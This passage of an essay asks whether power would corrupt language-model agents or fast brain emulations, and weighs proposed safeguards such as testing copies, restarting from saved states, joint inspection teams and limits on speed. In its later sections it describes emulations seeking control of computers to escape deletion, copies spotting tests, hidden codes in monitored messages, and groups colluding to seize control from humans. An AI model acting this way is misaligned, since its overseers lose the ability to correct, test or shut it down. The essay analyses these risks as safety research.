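None of these studies follows the same model over a long period, with and without authority, while measuring behavior that is equally possible in both conditions. Borah's study comes closest, but it lasts at most 12 rounds, and having power changes what the agent knows or can take.

One way to test whether authority changes a model's behaviour would be to have two copies of the model plan staff rotas for identical simulated hospital wards over 500 weeks. One copy could only recommend a rota, while the other could impose it and decide who gets extra pay. Both would be given the same goals and information, and neither would be told when the simulation ends. Every ten weeks, both would do an unrelated task in which they could cheat without being caught, such as reporting a private dice roll for a bonus. If the copy with authority began to cheat more than the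 other, and the gap widened over time, the difference could not easily be explained by opportunity, which is the same for both, or by the approaching end of the simulation.

The researchers could also stop a simulation in week 250, copy it with its entire history, and let the model keep its authority in one copy and lose it in the other, which is impossible with people. If the gap in cheating then closed, the conduct depended on holding power, but if the gap remained, the record of past conduct was probably enough to sustain it.

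To check for scripts, researchers could run the simulation with different job titles and with stories in which powerful people are usually kind. They could also tell the model to ignore its rank. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) reports that instructions can reduce some effects of unequal power, though how much varies between models. Both that paper and *Belief in Authority* (2026), in which agents had roles such as judge, manager and expert, partly concern how models respond to someone else's authority. A model could defer too readily to a judge and still behave well when playing one.

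Researchers would need about 200 runs with authority and 200 without, rather than five, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in cheating from 10% to 20%. They would also have to repeat the test as new models appeared, because studies can lag behind them. Two of the 2026 studies include GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

Even then, a long simulation might not show a lasting change in the model. What a language model learned in training normally stays fixed while people use it, and only the text it works from changes. If a model was acting like a tyrant by week 500, deleting the record of those weeks would return it to its starting point. To study something closer to a change of character, researchers would have to keep training the model on records of its own time in power, then test it without showing it those records.

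## Would a much faster human-level mind be corrupted?

Deleting the record of a language model's time in power would return the model to where it started. That would not work on an emulation of Daniel, because a working copy of his brain would have to change as it learned, as his own brain does. Years in charge of the rota could therefore alter its character.

The argument that power would corrupt a fast emulation, as it may corrupt some people, has four premises:

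1. The emulation keeps the motives and brain systems on which power acts.
2. Its speed makes it powerful and makes it feel powerful.
3. The effects of power last, or grow, over long stretches of subjective time.
4. The checks that restrain powerful people don't keep pace with it.

Someone who is 80% sure of each premise and thinks they are independent should be only about 41% sure of all four (0.8⁴). But the emulated Daniel could behave badly even if some of them are false. His character would change only if the first premise were true, and probably only if he felt powerful. An opportunity effect requires only that he has real power and that nobody can check him in time. He could then act, from his first day in the job, on wishes the human Daniel always had.

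People who distrust uploading, which means turning a person into an emulation, often stress this simpler danger. They point out that having human desires, as Joseph Stalin did, is very different from wanting other people to get what they desire. They fear that even a conscientious emulation might become an autocrat who runs everyone's life in detail for their own good.

The critics argue that a simulated palace and simulated servants would not be enough to satisfy a greedy emulation, because rulers also want security, the admiration of their peers, obedience and advantages for their relatives, and most of these involve real people. Dictators seldom retire once they have a palace, partly because they have made enemies and giving up power would be dangerous. The critics seem right. Simulated luxury would remove some reasons to steal, as wealth does, but would not satisfy an emulation that wanted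 the nurses to obey it.

### Would the copy keep the motives that power acts on?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, thinks evolution gave people a tendency to be corrupted by power. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he describes a person who sincerely believes that the current rulers are corrupt and that he would do better. Once this person has power, other inherited tendencies lead him to exploit it, though he never planned to. Ancestors who behaved this way left more descendants.

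If this is right, an accurate emulation of Daniel would inherit the tendency. It also couldn't rely on its own good intentions, because sincerely expecting to rule well is part of the tendency. An emulation could adopt the remedy Yudkowsky proposes for people, which is a firm rule against cheating to seize power, even when doing so seems to benefit everyone.

He thinks the tendency depends on particular brain circuits, so it would not appear by itself in a well-designed AI.

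Readers of Yudkowsky's essay raised two good objections. Phil Goetz suggested that corrupt conduct might benefit any agent that competes with others, whatever its origins, and that an AI could work this out in a millisecond. Another reader accepted this but thought an AI could drop the behaviour once it stopped being useful, whereas evolution builds lasting traits into animals. An emulation would face both problems, since it would have a human's inherited traits and might be in a position to benefit from selfishness.

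Stuart Armstrong doubted that power has to change people to corrupt them. He wrote that a builder who does favours for his friends is a good friend, while a politician who does the same is corrupt. People who gain power can become corrupt by carrying on as they always have. This opportunity effect requires no special adaptation.

There is little evidence for the evolutionary account. Yudkowsky's essay includes no experiments or comparisons between societies, and Goetz's and Armstrong's explanations fit many of the same facts. Hunter-gatherer bands also seem to have stopped any one member from gaining much more power than the others, which would have left less power to exploit. Hitler's having no children despite near-total power doesn't refute the account, because a tendency that evolved in small bands need not increase anyone's number of children today.

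Researchers could test the account by checking whether sincere reformers abuse office as often as cynics do, and whether they especially favour their relatives. But the first premise doesn't depend on the answer, because if power affects people through the approach system, an accurate copy of a brain would contain that system however it evolved.

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses davidad's plan to emulate people before 2040. The plan is to upload researchers who work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and run them faster. The organiser of the discussion suggests that an emulated human might come with a better guarantee of good aims than a language model. However, the emulation might not be accurate enough.

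Davidad sets out a standard argument that a scan could ignore most of the brain's chemistry:

- People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even more quickly.
- In so short a time, chemicals can cross the tiny gap between two neurons but cannot travel much further.
- The rest of the signalling must therefore be electrical, and in living tissue voltage differences exist only across membranes.
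- So the brain's information processing depends on its membranes and on the synapses, where neurons connect.

He thinks a map of the neurons' shapes and connections would not be enough. Their membranes contain many kinds of protein that affect how neurons respond, and a scan would have to measure how densely each kind is packed. He was about 70% confident that these proteins would be an obstacle. Another participant, Lisa Thiergart, thought that glia, which are brain cells other than neurons, might also matter. He put the chance of that at about 30%.

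The argument from reaction times is about quick thinking, but many effects of power would be slow. Confidence after a year of success, or dread of losing a position, may depend on hormones and on gradual changes inside cells. An emulation could answer questions just as Daniel would and still lack some of these effects. It might then be less excitable than he is when it gains power. But it might also lack the anxiety or guilt that holds him back, so an inaccurate copy would not necessarily be safer.

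An emulated brain would also have no glands, so its makers would have to set the levels of simulated hormones such as testosterone, which may have strengthened the effect of power on the Swiss student leaders. They could keep the level low, but nobody has shown that lowering testosterone would make a leader more honest.

Some researchers would instead train a computer model to predict what a person does, perhaps using recordings from the person's brain. Such a model might imitate Daniel well in situations he had already faced. But Daniel has never had great power, so the model would have no record of how he behaves with it and would have to extrapolate.

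### Would speed give it power, and over whom?

Speed gives a mind power only if it leads to control over something others need, and an emulation that is always waiting for slower colleagues may not feel powerful. Its power would also depend heavily on the law. One proposal would give all the copies of a person a single shared vote, so that nobody could win an election by copying themselves.

If the law treated emulations as property, most of the power would belong to whoever owned the computers. An owner could secretly torment emulations on a private server. The emulations could not threaten to overthrow their owner the way citizens can threaten an abusive government. Uploading might therefore corrupt people who never became emulations, because it would give them almost unlimited power over thousands of minds with little accountability.

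### Would the effects build up over centuries?

In ten calendar years, an emulation running at 100 times human speed would live through 1,000 years. No human evidence covers anything like this. Suppose power made a person more callous by 0.02 standard deviations a year, roughly the rate at which new supervisors became more conscientious, and compare that with random drift, in which each year moves the person a little in either direction. If the random steps are independent and have a standard deviation *s*, then the typical distance from the starting point after *n* years is

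*s* × √*n*

The table uses *s* = 0.05. All the figures are in standard deviations of the human population.

| Subjective time | Steady change | Typical random drift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 100 years | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 years | 20 | 1.6 |

A change of 20 standard deviations would produce someone far outside the human range, so a steady trend must slow down at some point, though nobody knows where. Random drift would be slower and could make the emulation kinder or crueller. But if many emulations drifted and the more ruthless ones gained control, ruthless minds would hold most of the power even though the drift had no direction.

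Some effects of power, such as the suspected collusion between Italian mayors and builders, depend on dealings with other people rather than on experienced time. An emulation's speed would help it little if it had to collude with human builders, but it could arrange to collude with other emulations in days. It would also hear less flattery from humans in each year it experienced, but it would have far more time to think up excuses for its actions before anyone disagreed with it.

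Defenders of uploading accept that values would change but point out that people usually approve of how their own values have changed. This is weak reassurance because people judge the change by the values they have now, so an emulation that had become cruel might be content with the change.

Emulations would make a better test possible. The hospital could save a copy of Daniel on his first day, run it after the other emulation had spent 50 subjective years in charge, and show it what that emulation had done. If the saved copy was appalled, this would be good evidence that the other had changed for the worse, or at least in a way that needed explaining. But the saved copy might object only because it had not learnt what 50 years in the job had taught the other, so the two would need time to talk.

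### Could emulations restrain one another?

Defenders of uploading answer the fourth premise by proposing many emulations rather than one. If a few turned out cruel, the others could band together and enforce rules on them, as people do now. Since they would all run at similar speeds, the others would not have to wait for humans to notice a problem.

How well this works depends on whether the emulations are different people. In the earlier example, 36 in every 1,000 people with power were dangerously reckless. If a government picked one person at random and made 1,000 copies, there would be a 3.6% chance that all 1,000 were reckless, at least at first, with nobody to restrain them. If it uploaded 1,000 different people, about 36 would probably be reckless, but more than 900 others could oppose them.

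The critics worry more about a race for speed. An emulation that obtained faster hardware could earn more, buy even faster hardware, and leave the other emulations as far behind as it had left humans. It would then have little reason to keep its agreement with the others, because it would no longer need their cooperation. Rules among emulations would therefore have to cover speed and access to hardware, and the emulations would have to adopt them while still roughly equal.

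Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how two countries that distrusted each other could send out joint inspection teams containing emulations loyal to each side. The inspectors would share everything they saw, and each could independently warn the outside world of a violation. Their messages would be short and public, making it hard to hide a code in them. Afterwards the countries would return the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so that neither side could use what they had learnt to plan an attack.

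This is better than asking a copy of Daniel to inspect Daniel, because the inspectors would have opposing loyalties. But it protects only the parties who have inspectors on the team. Two groups of emulations could keep their promises to each other and still agree to take control of every hospital from the humans.

### Reasons to expect a decent mind to stay decent

The first reason to doubt that such a mind would be corrupted is that power has a small effect on people on average, so plenty of powerful people behave as well as anyone else. This is less reassuring about a single emulation, because it might respond very differently from the average person, and any copies would probably respond the same way it does.

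People with a strong moral identity may also be unusually resistant to corruption, although honesty did not clearly protect the Swiss leaders. George Washington gave up command of his army when he might have tried to keep it. History has examples of both restraint and abuse, but we can't learn from them how often an ordinary person would do the same as Washington.

Secure power might help by removing fear, since a ruler nobody threatened would have no need to strike first. But an emulation might behave well because it depended on others for electricity and hardware, and could lose everything by angering them.

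These last two reasons conflict. If humans can switch the emulated Daniel off, his position is insecure and he has something to fear, but if nobody can, he no longer depends on them. A tolerable compromise may be that the hospital could remove him only after a fair hearing, and that he could expect to keep running, without authority, if he lost. He would then have a reason to behave well, but losing his job would not mean being switched off. He would also be less likely to cling to power for fear of enemies he had made, as dictators do.

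### Choosing and testing the person

A hospital that wanted a trustworthy emulation might start by choosing a trustworthy person, but selection effects would make this harder. An early scan might destroy the brain, and sceptics of davidad's plan expect the volunteers to be unusual people, perhaps fanatics. Others compare them to astronauts or mountaineers, who accept great danger for good reasons, and suggest that people who were already dying might volunteer. Either way, the first people emulated would probably not be ordinary. Offering great power as part of the job would also attract people who wanted to use it for their own benefit.

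Once the emulation existed, the hospital could test it in ways it couldn't test a human candidate. Shulman suggests putting copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while observing the software directly. The hospital could give a copy what seemed to be complete control of the rota for ten subjective years, see what it did, and appoint a fresh copy only if the first behaved well.

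A clean record would still leave a lot of doubt. If *n* separate trials produce no abuse, researchers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly

3 ÷ *n*

After 3,000 clean trials, the rate of abuse could still be as high as 0.1% per trial. If the real job consisted of 1,000 similar stretches of work, the chance of at least one abuse could be as high as 63%. The trials would also have to differ, because identical copies in identical situations might do the same thing 3,000 times. A clever copy might also guess that it was being tested.

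The tests could also do serious moral harm. If emulations are conscious, 3,000 ten-year trials would mean deceiving them for a total of 30,000 years of their lives, and the hospital would have to decide what to do with the copies afterwards. A tyrant could use the same tests to find the most obedient servants.

### Restarting from a saved state

The most direct way to deal with a slow change of character is to undo it. Shulman describes saving an emulation in a state that its owners trust, making copies for short periods of work, and replacing each one with a fresh copy before its values can drift. Employers might do this even if they didn't care about safety. They could save an emulated worker at his most alert, use a copy for a task of less than an hour, and delete it before it got tired or bored. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold on quick tasks.

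Restarting would work well against corruption that took years to develop, but it wouldn't prevent a change that happened in the first hour of power, since every new copy would go through the same hour. It also wouldn't prevent an opportunity effect. If Daniel had always wanted to punish a particular colleague, each new copy would want to punish her too.

Restarting would also throw away much of what makes an experienced manager good at the job. A Daniel who restarted every week would never get to know a new nurse or remember the previous week's mistakes. He could leave notes for the next copy, but a resentful copy could use them to pass on its resentments, which would bring back some of the change the restart was meant to remove.

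Copies might not agree to this either. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. He notes that this case concerns a person's future self, not a separate copy who split off earlier, so it is only indirect evidence that copies would accept deletion.

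Some emulations might consider deletion no worse than forgetting an evening, but Shulman expects those that care mainly about themselves to prefer escape. For them, each approaching restart would be a threat, and the easiest protection would be control over the computers. The safeguard would then give them a new reason to seek power.

Shulman therefore pays most attention to what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members would willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group could fill an army, a civil service and a police force with copies whose loyalty never changed, possibly with one copy to watch each resident. It could use them to uphold a liberal democracy or, he warns, to create a permanent totalitarian state.

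The danger of restarting every official from the same loyal state seems to outweigh the benefit of preventing drift. Restarts would remove the protection people get when a dictator's deputies lose faith in him or refuse an order. They could keep a bad ruler's servants as stable as a good ruler's, while the ruler himself could avoid being restarted.

### Short runs and slower speeds

The hospital could instead run the emulation for one limited task and then stop it, without handing the job to another copy. A run of a few subjective days would leave little time for flattery, alliances or gradual changes in character. This approach suits tasks like checking a design better than tasks like managing people, who need a manager who remembers what they agreed last month.

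Short runs also create the equivalent of a final term in office. An emulation that expected to be deleted soon would have even less to lose than a Brazilian mayor who could not seek reelection. One remedy would be to pause the emulation instead of deleting it, and promise to run it again if its work passed a later inspection. That would restore some accountability if the emulation believed the promise.

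Limiting speed would be the simplest way to address the fourth premise, since human inspectors can keep up with a mind that runs at roughly their own pace. But it would give up the main advantage of emulations. Davidad's plan depends on running researchers faster, in the hope that they will solve the alignment problem in time.

Competition would make such limits hard to keep. Shulman argues that economies of emulations might double every few weeks, so a country that allowed more productive methods could soon overwhelm one that banned them. If speed gave a similar advantage, each country would be reluctant to slow down without good evidence that the others had done the same. Joint inspection teams might supply that evidence, but they would have to be fast themselves.

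The hospital might do better to limit how quickly an emulation could act, and let it think as fast as it liked. Daniel could plan rotas at 1,000 times human speed, but the nurses would have a day to read each order and object before it took effect. He could pause himself until they answered. He would keep most of the benefit of speed in planning but lose much of his advantage in a dispute. The delay would work badly on a night when half the staff were ill and somebody had to redraw the rota within the hour, so the hospital would need an exception for emergencies, and someone other than Daniel would have to decide what counted as one.
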